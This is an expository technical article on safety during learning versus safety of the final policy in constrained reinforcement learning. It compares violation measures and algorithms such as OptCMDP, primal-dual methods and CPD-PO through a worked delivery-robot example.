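# Safety during learning and safety of the final policy in reinforcement learning

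## What is safety during learning, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. It acts according to a policy, which gives the probability of taking each available action in each state at each step. Most of the theory assumes that learning takes place over K episodes of H steps each, with a return to the starting point after every episode. The learner chooses a policy before each episode, follows it to the end, and uses the record of what happened to choose the next one. At first, it does not know how actions change the state or which actions earn reward, and it can only find out by trying them.

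Some of what it tries may do harm. Random exploration can end in damage or injury, and García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count among the possible victims the agent itself, the learning system and outsiders. To bring harm into the mathematics, researchers attach a second number to each action beside the reward: the cost. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns in an episode on average, and C(π) for the total cost it incurs on average. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is then the problem

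maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold that somebody fixes in advance. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, state the problem in this form, with each reward and cost between 0 and 1, so that both totals lie between 0 and H. Other authors constrain a benefit from below instead of a cost from above, which turns the signs round and changes nothing else. A policy is safe, in this vocabulary, if its expected cost is at or below τ.

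Suppose a delivery robot makes one decision per episode, and its expected cost must not exceed 0.20. A cautious policy has expected reward 0.3 and expected cost 0.10, while a fast one has expected reward 0.9 and expected cost 0.40. The fast policy violates the constraint, and the cautious one uses only half of the allowed cost. The robot can get more reward than the cautious policy and still satisfy the constraint by choosing between the two at random. If it chooses the fast policy with probability p, its expected cost is 0.10 + 0.30p and its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.6p, so the constraint holds for p up to 1/3. At p = 1/3, the expected cost is 0.20 and the expected reward is 0.5, the highest that any safe policy can achieve here.

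The best safe policy tosses a coin, which is typical of CMDPs. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress that the optimal policy may have to be random, whereas a decision process without constraints always has an optimal policy that never randomises. The usual method of computing the best policy, working backwards from the last step, can also fail, because the cost that one decision may incur depends on the costs of all the others. The standard remedy is linear programming. Its variables are the probabilities that the policy reaches a given state at a given step and takes a given action there. The expected cost C(π) is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the corresponding cost, so it is linear in them. If one of two policies is chosen at random, the expected cost is the average of their expected costs, weighted by the probability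 of choosing each.

### Two promises

A learning method for a CMDP can guarantee that the final policy it returns is safe, and it can also guarantee that every policy it executes during learning is safe, starting with the first episode. The first guarantee is enough when training takes place in a simulator and only the final policy is deployed, but training on real streets or on patients requires the second.

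In an early definition of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández wrote that constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" covers both safety during learning and safety of the final policy, which has allowed the term to be applied to very different methods. Their example is a helicopter control task from a 2009 competition, which scored contestants on performance after the learning phase. They observe that on a real robot that learns as it operates, it is worth reducing catastrophes during the learning phase as well.

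A later survey, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), splits the "and/or" into two categories. Safety after convergence requires only the final policy to be safe, while safety during training requires all intermediate policies to be safe. According to the survey, methods in the first, weaker category can learn efficiently because they put no hard limits on exploration, but in some cases they may struggle to reach a safe policy at all.

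Few methods are guaranteed to be safe during training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) records whether representative methods have theoretical guarantees of safety during training and after convergence. For the expected-cost constraint, it lists 18 methods that learn by interacting with their environment. One of them, *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), has both guarantees. Five have only the guarantee after convergence, and the other twelve, including the well-known CPO and RCPO, have neither. The list is a selection, and a method without a guarantee may still behave well. But the phrase "safe reinforcement learning" in a title does not imply that the method was safe during learning.

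Theorists use "the policy returned at the end" for two different objects. One is the last iterate, which is the policy the learner holds when it stops. The other is the mixture policy, which picks one of the K policies produced during learning uniformly at random and runs it. Many guarantees about the returned policy apply only to the mixture.

### Counting violations

Safety guarantees range from covering only the final policy to covering every episode. Researchers measure the degrees in between with sums over the K episodes. Let πₖ be the policy in episode k, and π⋆ the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

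| Measure | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Σₖ [R(π⋆) − R(πₖ)] | reward regret, weak regret |
| Signed violation | Σₖ [C(πₖ) − τ] | weak, soft or cumulative violation |
| Positive violation | Σₖ max{0, C(πₖ) − τ} | strong or hard violation |
| Zero violation | Pr{C(πₖ) ≤ τ for every k} ≥ 1 − δ | episode-wise safety |

Regret is the total reward the learner loses by not playing π⋆ from the start. Theorists look for sublinear bounds, which grow more slowly than K. For example, if regret is of order √K, the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K.

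Signed violation is the sum, over all episodes, of the expected cost minus the threshold. For the robot, a fast episode adds 0.20 and a cautious one subtracts 0.10, so two cautious episodes cancel out one fast one. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellations". They could bound the sum of only the positive violations for their algorithms that solve a linear program in each episode. For their Lagrangian algorithms, which tend to swing back and forth across the threshold, they could bound only the signed sum.

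Positive violation gives no credit for safe episodes, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) describes two settings where this is the right measure. In a power grid, excesses build up mechanical or thermal stress. In automated anaesthesia, a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm, and giving the next patient too little does not help a patient who got too much. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall, where driving overly carefully in the next episode does not make up for the crash.

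Zero violation is the strictest entry in the table. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K policies are safe. The user picks δ, a small number that allows for the chance that unrepresentative samples make the learner's cost estimates wrong. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call this requirement "episode-wise" in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*. No learner can meet it from the first episode in an unknown environment without outside knowledge, usually a baseline policy that is already safe.

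Two details in these definitions complicate comparisons between papers. The first is that the terms of regret can be negative. An unsafe policy may earn more than π⋆ because only π⋆ has to respect the constraint. This surplus offsets reward that the learner lost in other episodes, so regret can be low because the learner violated the constraint. Efroni and colleagues, and later Müller and colleagues, therefore also bound a positive version of regret that counts only the episodes in which the learner earned less than π⋆. The two versions are equal when every policy the learner uses is safe, because no safe policy can earn more than π⋆.

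The phrase "bounded constraint violation", which Liu and colleagues use in their title, can also mislead. Their formula adds up the signed terms and then takes the positive part of the total, so episodes can cancel each other out. Its plus sign makes it easy to misread as the positive violation. Their zero-violation result, for learners that know a strictly safe policy, uses the strict definition in the last row of the table.

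When a task has several constraints, authors usually compute the sum for each and report the largest. Researchers who experiment with deep neural networks use similar but rougher measures. *CRAX* (2026) adds up the excess over the cost budget during training, and *CSPO* (2026) reports the fraction of training epochs above the limit.

### Which bound implies which

In any episode, C(πₖ) − τ is at most max{0, C(πₖ) − τ}. Signed violation therefore never exceeds positive violation, so any upper bound on positive violation also bounds signed violation. If all K policies are safe, positive violation is 0 and signed violation is at most 0. Zero violation is therefore the strongest guarantee, followed by a bound on positive violation and then the same bound on signed violation.

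A guarantee on a weaker measure of safety usually does not imply one on a stronger measure. Efroni and colleagues point out that a bound on the signed sum of violations does not bound the positive sum. A small positive sum, in turn, does not mean that every episode was safe. Only a positive sum of exactly zero guarantees that. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the two conditions are equivalent, since a sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is zero.

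A signed bound gives a guarantee about the mixture policy at the end of learning. If the signed violation after K episodes is at most B, then the policies played so far had an average expected cost of at most τ + B/K. By linearity, this average is the expected cost of the mixture policy. If B grows like √K, the mixture exceeds the threshold by at most order 1/√K, which becomes arbitrarily small with enough episodes. However, the bound places no limit on any particular πₖ. Müller and colleagues describe a learner that alternates between a very safe policy and an unsafe one so that the errors cancel exactly. Its signed violations sum to zero and its mixture is safe, but it breaks the constraint in every second episode for as long as it runs.

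The guarantee for the mixture also depends on how the user draws from it, because its expected cost is an average over the possible draws. A user who draws a new policy for each episode gets that average over time, but one who draws once and keeps the result may run an unsafe policy indefinitely. A signed bound also doesn't protect a user who keeps the last iterate, since the learner may stop on an unsafe episode.

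A bound on the positive violation limits how many episodes can exceed the cost threshold τ by a given tolerance ε or more. Each episode whose expected cost does so adds at least ε to the positive violation, so if the total is at most B, there can be at most B/ε such episodes. Müller and colleagues use this argument to show that under a sublinear bound, the share of such episodes goes to zero. If B = √K, ignoring constants, a run of 3,000 episodes has a positive violation of at most about 55, which allows about 274 fast episodes by the delivery robot, or 9%. With 300,000 episodes, the share falls to 0.9%.

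The counting argument does not establish when the bad episodes occur. They could all come at the start, where one would expect them. It also misses small excesses. A learner that exceeds the threshold by 1/√K in each of K episodes has a total positive violation of only √K, even though none of its episodes is safe. Müller and colleagues mention a standard fix for this, which is to run the learner against a slightly lower threshold than the real one. An episode then violates the real threshold only if it exceeds the lowered one by more than the difference between them, so the counting argument applies to strict violations. Lowering the threshold slightly reduces reward.

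Sublinear bounds also vary widely in strength. The bound that Müller and colleagues prove for their algorithm grows like K^0.93. After a million episodes, it still allows an average violation per episode of 0.38 times the initial value, so it guarantees that the average violation dies out, but only very slowly. Their simulations did better than the bound. Zuo, Wang and He aim to keep the positive violation nearly constant however long learning lasts, and a bound of that kind limits the number of bad episodes almost independently of K.

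### Cautious, cautious, fast

Suppose the delivery robot runs for 3,000 episodes, repeating a cycle of two cautious episodes followed by a fast one. Each cycle changes its signed violation by −0.10 − 0.10 + 0.20 = 0. The best safe policy earns 0.5 per episode, so each cautious episode adds 0.2 to regret and each fast one subtracts 0.4, which also sums to zero over a cycle. Signed violation and regret are therefore both zero after 3,000 episodes, even though the robot has run a policy at twice the permitted cost 1,000 times. Positive violation does not allow cancellation, so it is 1,000 × 0.20 = 200.

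| Behaviour over 3,000 episodes | Regret | Signed violation | Positive violation | Expected fast runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 600 | −300 | 0 | 0 |
| Always fast | −1,200 | 600 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Cautious, cautious, fast | 0 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Fast with probability 1/3, afresh each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The positive version of regret would also reveal the schedule, since it comes to 2,000 × 0.2 = 400. The measure that Liu and colleagues use for bounded violation would not, because the running signed total never rises above zero and its positive part is therefore zero after every episode. The order of the episodes also matters little. If the robot played cautious 2,000 times and then fast 1,000 times, it would violate the constraint in every episode of the last third of its run but finish with the same four totals.

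In the last row of the table, the robot uses the same policy throughout. At the start of each episode, it chooses fast with probability 1/3 and cautious otherwise. This is the best safe policy worked out earlier, and its expected cost is 0.20 in every episode. Its signed and positive violations are both zero. It also meets the definition of zero violation, the strictest in the table, because no episode's policy exceeds the threshold. Yet it makes 1,000 fast runs on average, as many as the schedule does, with a standard deviation of about 26.

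About a third of the runs are fast in both cases. Under the schedule, the choice of a fast run is made before the episode begins, so the measure counts it against that episode. With the coin, the choice is made after the policy is fixed, so the measure uses only the average over the coin's two outcomes. The coin policy is the mixture policy of the schedule, so the same long-run behavior scores 200 when treated as 3,000 policies and 0 when treated as one.

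Positive violation does reflect how risk is distributed across episodes, and some people will care about that. Suppose each episode involves a different customer. Under the schedule, every third customer faces an expected cost of 0.40, and an observer could identify those customers in advance. With the coin, every customer faces an expected cost of 0.20 before the toss. A small positive violation also rules out a long stretch of seriously unsafe policies, such as the robot's 1,000 fast episodes at the end. But the total expected harm is the same under the schedule and the coin.

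### What expected cost leaves out

All of these measures are built on C(π), a policy's expected cost over an episode, so none of them measures what happened in a given run. Bura and colleagues state that both reward and constraint satisfaction are "computed in an expected sense for a given policy".

Suppose a cost of 1 means the robot collided and a cost of 0 means it did not, so that the cautious policy collides in 10% of runs and the fast policy in 40%. On the schedule, the expected number of collisions is 200 in the 2,000 cautious runs and 400 in the 1,000 fast runs. The 200 collisions in cautious runs do not count as violations, because the policy was safe, but the 600 fast runs without a collision do. With the coin, the expected total is again 600 collisions, yet the positive violation is zero, because a threshold of 0.20 on this cost permits a collision in one run out of five, which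 is the expected rate here.

If the cost counts entries into unsafe states, lowering τ tightens the limit on the probability of an incident in each episode. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode is at most the expected number of such entries. Capping the expected number at 0.001 therefore also caps the probability at one in a thousand per episode. But the cap applies to each episode separately, so over 3,000 episodes it still allows three incidents on average. Setting τ to 0 would rule out incidents altogether, since costs cannot be negative and an average of zero means that no run ever incurs any. But then no policy can have an expected cost strictly below the threshold, and most of the guarantees need one that does. Yu and colleagues, for instance, assume that such a policy is known, so their threshold must be above zero.

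How much this matters depends on what the cost represents. Bura and colleagues motivate their work with the average power a wireless device radiates, and with limiting how often an autonomous vehicle brakes or accelerates, for passenger comfort. For quantities like these, the average is close to what people care about. For rare disasters, it can be badly misleading, a problem that predates CMDPs and also affects rewards. García and Fernández reproduce an example in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310, apart from a later term common to both. A learner that compares expected returns picks the first policy, even though its worst-case return is 44 and the second policy's is still 310.

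Wachi and colleagues list a stricter formulation, in which the total cost of an episode must stay below the threshold with probability 1. The coin policy fails this rule, whether its cost comes from rare collisions or from a steady 0.40 on each fast run. If the cost comes from collisions, the cautious policy fails too, because one in ten of its runs costs 1. The robot then has no permissible policy, which shows how demanding the rule is when the environment is random.

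Constraints on each step are another stricter kind of requirement. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) applies the threshold to every decision, so a low-cost step cannot make up for a high-cost one. This can be more than a task needs. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy briefly but must not run out of battery, so a limit on total energy use makes more sense. The threshold in Zuo, Stradi and colleagues also applies to an action's mean cost, so the action's cost on a particular occasion can exceed it.

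## Why do some learners violate the constraint on the way to a safe policy?

Müller and colleagues point out that some violation is unavoidable without outside knowledge, because a learner has to try an action before it can learn that the action is unsafe. Two widely studied families of algorithms violate the constraint far more often than that. Optimistic planners do so because they solve the whole constrained problem before each episode using cost estimates that are deliberately too low. Primal-dual methods put a weight on cost and adjust it as they learn, which can make them oscillate around the threshold even with exact knowledge of every cost.

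### Optimistic planning

Efroni and colleagues introduced OptCMDP, the standard optimistic planner. For each state, action and step, the learner counts how many times, n, it has taken that action there, and averages the rewards, costs and next states that followed. It puts a confidence interval around each average, which narrows roughly like 1/√n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain all the true values in every episode. Many CMDPs fit inside these intervals, and any of them could be the real one. Before each episode, OptCMDP searches these CMDPs and all policies for the pair that gives the highest reward while keeping expected cost at or below τ. The learner plays that policy for one episode, updates its averages with what it observed, and searches again.

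The algorithm can always find the most favourable costs and rewards by taking the lower end of each cost interval and the upper end of each reward interval. It has to choose the transition probabilities and the policy together, because the value of reaching a state depends on what the policy does from there.

It does this with an extended version of the linear program for a known CMDP. That program's variables, the probabilities qₕ(s, a) of reaching state s at step h and taking action a there, together form the policy's occupancy measure. For the delivery robot's best safe policy, which makes a single decision, the measure has two entries, 2/3 for cautious and 1/3 for fast. In longer tasks the entries must fit together, since the probability of being in a state at step h has to equal the probability of arriving there from step h − 1:

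Σₐ qₕ(s, a) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ Pₕ₋₁(s | s′, a′) · qₕ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here Pₕ₋₁(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. Any nonnegative numbers qₕ(s, a) that satisfy this equation and match the starting state correspond to some policy. Dividing qₕ(s, a) by the sum of qₕ over all actions in state s gives the probability that the policy chooses a in that state at step h.

If P is unknown, the right-hand side multiplies one unknown by another and the program is no longer linear. Efroni and colleagues avoid this by using as the variable the joint probability of being in state s, taking action a and moving to the next state s′. The equation above and the confidence intervals are both linear in that variable, but the program now has on the order of S²AH variables. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that is about 2 million, and the learner has to solve the program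 again before every episode.

A second algorithm from the same paper, OptCMDP-bonus, plans with the average transitions observed so far and makes up for their inaccuracy by lowering the cost estimates further. This needs only about SAH variables, or 20,000 in the example. Its guarantee is weaker because each algorithm's bound is the sum of a term that grows like √K and a term that does not depend on K, and the second term is much larger for OptCMDP-bonus. If each action in the example leads to at most five next states, this fixed term is about 9 million for OptCMDP and 3 trillion for OptCMDP-bonus, ignoring constants and logarithms. No episode can exceed the threshold by more than H = 20, so the bounds guarantee nothing new for roughly the first 450,000 episodes of OptCMDP and the first 160 billion of OptCMDP-bonus. These are worst-case figures, and either algorithm may do much better in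 practice.

### How optimism leads to unsafe episodes

As long as the intervals contain the true values, a policy's cost in the most favourable plausible CMDP is never above its true cost. Every safe policy therefore looks safe, and the learner never rules out the best one. Efroni and colleagues make this a design requirement. But some unsafe policies look safe too. The learner chooses whichever apparently safe policy appears to offer the most reward, and it has often underestimated that policy's cost.

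Suppose the delivery robot knows both rewards and the cost of the cautious policy, and has only the cost of the fast policy left to learn. With K = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, the lower end of the paper's interval is about 5.3/√n below the average cost observed over n fast runs. If that average stays at 0.40, the lower end remains below 0.20 until the robot has made about 709 fast runs. Until then, the robot treats the fast policy as safe and drives fast in every episode. After that it mixes the two policies, but by episode 3,000 it still drives fast with probability 0.54 instead of 1/3, at an expected cost of 0.26. Its positive violation is about 356, compared with 200 for the cautious, cautious, fast schedule.

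The robot also exceeds the cost threshold throughout learning, because it always uses the full cost allowance by its own estimates, and those estimates are too low. With probability at least 95%, none of the 3,000 policies has a true expected cost below 0.20.

Even so, the total grows slowly. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, split the excess cost of an episode into two parts:

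C(πₖ) − τ = [C(πₖ) − C̃(πₖ)] + [C̃(πₖ) − τ]

where C̃(πₖ) is the learner's optimistic estimate of the policy's cost. They call the sum of the first bracket over the episodes the estimation error and the sum of the second the optimisation error. OptCMDP solves its program exactly, so C̃(πₖ) never exceeds τ and only the estimation error can cause violations.

For the robot, the estimation error in an episode is the probability of a fast run times the gap between the true cost of fast driving and its estimate. The gap is about 5.3/√n, so each fast run adds about that much to the total. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is less than 2√N, and the number of fast runs N cannot exceed K, so the positive violation is at most of order √K. In larger environments, the same reasoning applies to each combination of state, action and step. An underestimated cost adds to the violation only if the policy reaches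 that combination, and each visit gives the learner data that improves the estimate.

Over 300,000 episodes, the same calculation gives a positive violation of about 3,900. The run is 100 times as long as before, but the total is only 11 times as large, and the average excess per episode falls from 0.12 to 0.013.

### Putting a price on cost

Solving a large linear program before every episode becomes too expensive as the number of states grows. Primal-dual methods avoid it by moving the constraint into the objective, which is then called the Lagrangian:

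L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · [C(π) − τ]

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty per unit of expected cost. With λ fixed, the learner faces an ordinary decision problem in which each action's reward is its original reward minus λ times its cost. The learner can solve this problem by working backwards from the last step, which the constraint had prevented it from doing. The best safe policy and the right λ form a saddle point of L, where the policy maximizes L for that λ and λ minimizes L for that policy.

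To look for the balance point, the learner adjusts both after each episode. Müller and colleagues write the standard updates in a form equivalent to

πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) · exp(η · Qₖ(s, a))

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η · [C̃(πₖ) − τ], kept between 0 and a cap λmax

where Qₖ(s, a) is the expected total of reward minus λₖ times cost from that point to the end of the episode, and η is a small step size. Actions with a high Q become more likely. The price goes up after an episode whose estimated cost was above the threshold and down after one below it. OptPrimalDual-CMDP, another algorithm from Efroni and colleagues, works in this way. Their OptDual-CMDP updates the price similarly but switches in every episode to the best policy for the current price. Many deep reinforcement learning methods also rely on a Lagrangian, so the behaviour of these updates matters well beyond small theoretical problems.

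### Why the policy and the price go in circles

Suppose the robot knows all its rewards and costs exactly. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, a fast run is worth 0.9 − 0.4λ and a cautious one 0.3 − 0.1λ, which are equal at λ = 2. The best policy is to always drive fast when λ is below 2 and to always drive cautiously when it is above 2. The coin policy, which is the right answer, is optimal only at exactly λ = 2, where it ties with the other two.

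With OptDual-CMDP, an initial Lagrange multiplier of 0 and η = 0.1, the robot drives fast for the first 100 episodes, which raises the multiplier to 2. From then on, each fast episode raises the multiplier by 0.02 and each cautious one lowers it by 0.01. The dual method therefore produces a repeating schedule of cautious, cautious, fast. Reducing η makes the initial fast stretch longer but doesn't change the later pattern.

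Changing the policy gradually does not solve the problem. While the Lagrange multiplier is below 2, the probability of a fast run rises. Once that probability passes 1/3, the expected cost exceeds the threshold and the multiplier starts to rise. When the multiplier reaches 2, the robot is still driving fast much too often, so the multiplier keeps rising and the probability starts to fall. The probability drops well below 1/3 before the multiplier returns to 2 and the probability can rise again. With very small steps, the pair (probability, multiplier) traces a closed loop around the solution (1/3, 2) without getting closer to it. If the robot starts with a 50% probability of a fast run and a multiplier of 0, the probability ranges from almost 0 to about 98% over the loop. At η = 0.1, one loop takes about 700 episodes, including about 260 in a row with an expected cost above the threshold.

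The estimated cost averages τ over a full cycle because the multiplier ends where it began, so its rises and falls cancel. More generally, if the multiplier never hits 0 or its cap λmax, its total change over K episodes is η times the summed signed violation, which is the sum of the estimated cost minus τ. Keeping the multiplier below λmax therefore limits that sum to λmax/η, which is of order √K when η is of order 1/√K. The mixture policy's excess then shrinks to zero as K grows. The multiplier does not track positive violation in the same way, because the decrease after a safe episode cancels the increase after an unsafe one. The robot's positive violation grows by the same amount every cycle, in proportion to K.

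Efroni and colleagues suspected that their result for these algorithms was weaker because of the methods themselves, not just a gap in the proof. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could have a sublinear bound on positive violation.

### Damping the oscillation

The 2023 paper by Müller and colleagues gave a first, partial answer with OptAug-CMDP. It uses the augmented Lagrangian, an older technique from optimisation that adds a squared penalty. In each episode, the learner picks the policy that maximises

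R̃(π) − (1/2η) · max{0, λ + η · [C̃(π) − τ]}²

where R̃ is the optimistic reward estimate, and then updates the price as before. Because the penalty grows with the square of the excess, a mixture can beat both pure policies. If the robot knows its costs and uses η = 100, its first policy drives fast with probability 0.40, at an expected cost of 0.22. This excess of 0.02 raises the price from 0 to exactly 2. The second policy is the coin policy with probability 1/3, and the robot stays there.

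For unknown environments, the paper proves that both the positive violation and the positive version of regret grow only like √K. But the squared penalty makes choosing a policy much harder. Dynamic programming cannot solve the problem in one pass, so the learner has to approximate the solution by solving a long series of ordinary decision problems. With the step sizes and accuracies used in the proof, the bound on the length of this series grows like the fifth power of the number of episodes played, so doubling the number of episodes multiplies the bound for a single policy update by 32.

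The learner must also know a strictly safe policy and its margin d from the start. In a first phase, it plays only that policy so that its optimistic estimates stabilize. The required length of this phase grows like 1/d² when d is small. Liu and colleagues showed in 2021 that other algorithms can avoid violations altogether when given such a policy. Someone whose main concern is safety would therefore have little reason to choose OptAug-CMDP, although it does show that a Lagrangian method need not oscillate.

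In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, published a year later, Müller and colleagues dropped the need for a known safe policy. They keep the cheap gradual updates and apply them to a regularised Lagrangian:

L_w(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + w · [ℋ(π) + λ²/2]

ℋ(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and w is a small positive weight. The policy maximises this expression, so it now gains from being random and is slower to rush to an extreme. The price minimises it, so high prices are penalised. In the updates, this adds −w · log πₖ(a | s) to the reward for each action and changes the price rule to

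λₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηw) · λₖ + η · [C̃(πₖ) − τ]

again kept between 0 and λmax. The price now loses a small fraction of its value in every episode. This acts like friction on a pendulum, and the swings die out.

If the robot uses w = 0.01 and η = 0.1, its swings eventually shrink by about 0.1% per episode, and it settles on a policy that slightly exceeds the cost limit. Excess cost raises λ and the friction term lowers it, so λ stays constant only when the excess equals wλ, or about 0.02. The robot ends up driving fast in 40% of episodes, at an expected cost of 0.22. A smaller w brings the final policy closer to the true solution but damps the swings more slowly.

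Müller and colleagues prove that the last iterate can come as close to the best safe policy as the user likes if w, η and λmax are chosen suitably. This property, called last-iterate convergence, lets the user keep the current policy. Even when the learner can compute the exact reward and cost of every policy, the number of updates in the bound grows like 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies that number by 1,024.

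For unknown environments, the two requirements on w lead to the bound of K^(13/14), or about K^0.93, on positive violation. The proof sets w = K^(−1/7) and lets the cap λmax on the Lagrange multiplier grow like K^(1/14). One part of the error in each episode is proportional to wλmax and another to 1/λmax. Both shrink like K^(−1/14), so their sum over K episodes grows like K^(13/14). Halving the bound on average violation therefore takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as many episodes, compared with 4 times as many under a √K bound.

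These settings are far too cautious for practical use. For a run of a million episodes, they give w = 0.14, and with that much regularisation the robot settles on driving fast in 86% of episodes, at an expected cost of 0.36. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical settings need very long runs to show any benefit, and they tuned the parameters by hand for their experiments.

Those experiments compared the regularised algorithm with the standard primal-dual updates on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps. The problems were built so that actions with high rewards tended to violate the constraint, since otherwise satisfying it would have been easy and nothing would have oscillated. The plots show the best of six parameter settings for each algorithm, averaged over five runs. The standard updates kept violating the constraint throughout the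 runs, while the regularised algorithm's swings faded and its positive violation grew sublinearly. The standard updates did better on the signed measures. Changing their learning rate made them oscillate faster or slower but did not reduce the size of the swings. The problems are tiny and have a single constraint, but the results confirm that the oscillation occurs in practice and that regularisation removes it.

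### Reaching √K with two prices

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, closed the gap between K^(13/14) and √K. Their algorithm, CPD-PO, switches the weight on the costs between two values instead of adjusting it gradually. After each episode, it compares an optimistic estimate of the cost of the policy just played with the threshold. The weight for that episode is 0 if the estimate is at or below the threshold, and (H + 1)/ρ if it is above, where ρ is the Slater margin, the largest distance below the threshold that any policy can achieve. The algorithm then updates the policy using the rewards minus the weighted costs.

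The penalty for exceeding the threshold is set high enough that an unsafe policy always scores lower than the best safe one. The most cautious available policy and its mixtures with other policies make it possible to trade cost for reward. This limits how much reward an unsafe policy can gain over the best safe policy to H/ρ for each unit by which it exceeds the threshold. A penalty of (H + 1)/ρ per unit is larger than that gain.

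For the robot, ρ is 0.10 and the high multiplier is 20. If it drives fast with probability p, its score is 0.3 + 0.6p for p up to 1/3 and 2.3 − 5.4p beyond that. With two multipliers, the score therefore peaks sharply at p = 1/3, where the coin policy scores 0.5. Driving fast every time scores −3.1. Under the ordinary Lagrangian with the right multiplier of 2, all values of p score the same, so nothing keeps the policy at 1/3.

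This prevents episodes from cancelling each other out. If the costs were known, no episode could score higher than the best safe policy, so an unsafe episode could not offset losses in others. CPD-PO updates its policy with an existing algorithm that has a regret bound of order √K even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as they do here whenever the penalty jumps. The total shortfall in score is therefore at most of order √K. A penalty of H/ρ per unit of excess cost would already keep violations from raising the score above that of the best safe policy, so the extra 1/ρ makes every unit of excess cost push the score below that level. Since the total shortfall is bounded, the positive violation is too. The real costs are unknown, and CPD-PO uses optimistic estimates of them, but the resulting errors also add up to order √K.

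| Algorithm | Bound on positive violation | Episodes needed to halve the average | Must know in advance | Main work per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | √K | 4 times as many | only that a safe policy exists | linear program, about S²AH variables |
| OptCMDP-bonus | √K | 4 times as many | only that a safe policy exists | linear program, about SAH variables |
| OptDual-CMDP, OptPrimalDual-CMDP | none below order K | no guarantee | a limit on the price | dynamic programming |
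| OptAug-CMDP | √K | 4 times as many | a strictly safe policy and its margin d | many rounds of dynamic programming |
| Regularised primal-dual | K^(13/14) | 16,384 times as many | Slater margin ρ | evaluating one policy |
| CPD-PO | √K | 4 times as many | Slater margin ρ | evaluating and updating one policy |

The table doesn't show large differences in the other factors. The bound for OptCMDP contains H², while the one for CPD-PO contains H⁴ when both papers' states are counted in the same way. CPD-PO also needs the margin ρ as an input, and it's not obvious how a learner in an unknown environment would obtain it. If the learner's guess is too small, the penalties still outweigh any reward gained from violations, but they are larger and the regret bound is worse. Müller and colleagues state that their regularised algorithm needs no prior knowledge, yet the step size and the cap on the Lagrange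 multiplier in their theorem both depend on the same margin. Stradi and colleagues give proofs but no experiments, so it's unclear how well using two multiplier values works in practice.

The word "optimal" in their title describes how the bounds grow with K. This is justified for regret, since known lower bounds rule out growth slower than √K in general. No such lower bound applies to violation, because a learner that knows a safe policy can reduce it to zero.

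### Limits on single steps

How fast violation has to grow also depends on the kind of constraint. Zuo and colleagues' 2026 paper on step-wise constraints requires every action to have a mean cost of at most a threshold τ. Their algorithm, SVAE, starts with all actions as candidates. It removes an action once the lower end of its cost interval is above τ, or once the action has led to a state with no candidates left. SVAE doesn't need to start from a safe policy, but it assumes that one exists. In the worst case, its positive violation grows like √K. If every action that exceeds the threshold does so by at least a fixed amount, the bound grows only like a power of log K.

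The delivery robot example shows where the improvement comes from. Under a step-wise threshold of 0.20, the robot is never allowed to drive fast, so it only has to learn that a fast run costs more than 0.20. With the same confidence intervals as before, that takes about 709 fast runs when K is 3,000 and 939 when K is 300,000. The positive violation is about 142 for the smaller K and 188 for the larger, compared with 356 and 3,900 under the constraint on expected cost. The expected-cost constraint allows the robot to drive fast some of the time, so it needs an increasingly precise estimate of the cost to get the proportion right. However, the best policy under the step-wise constraint is always cautious, and its reward is 0.3 per episode instead of 0.5.

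### Constraints that change

All the bounds so far assume that average rewards and costs stay the same from one episode to the next. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if these averages can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear violation and sublinear regret relative to the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraint on average over the whole run. The obstacle is the changing costs, since sublinear bounds on both regret and positive violation are possible when only the rewards change.

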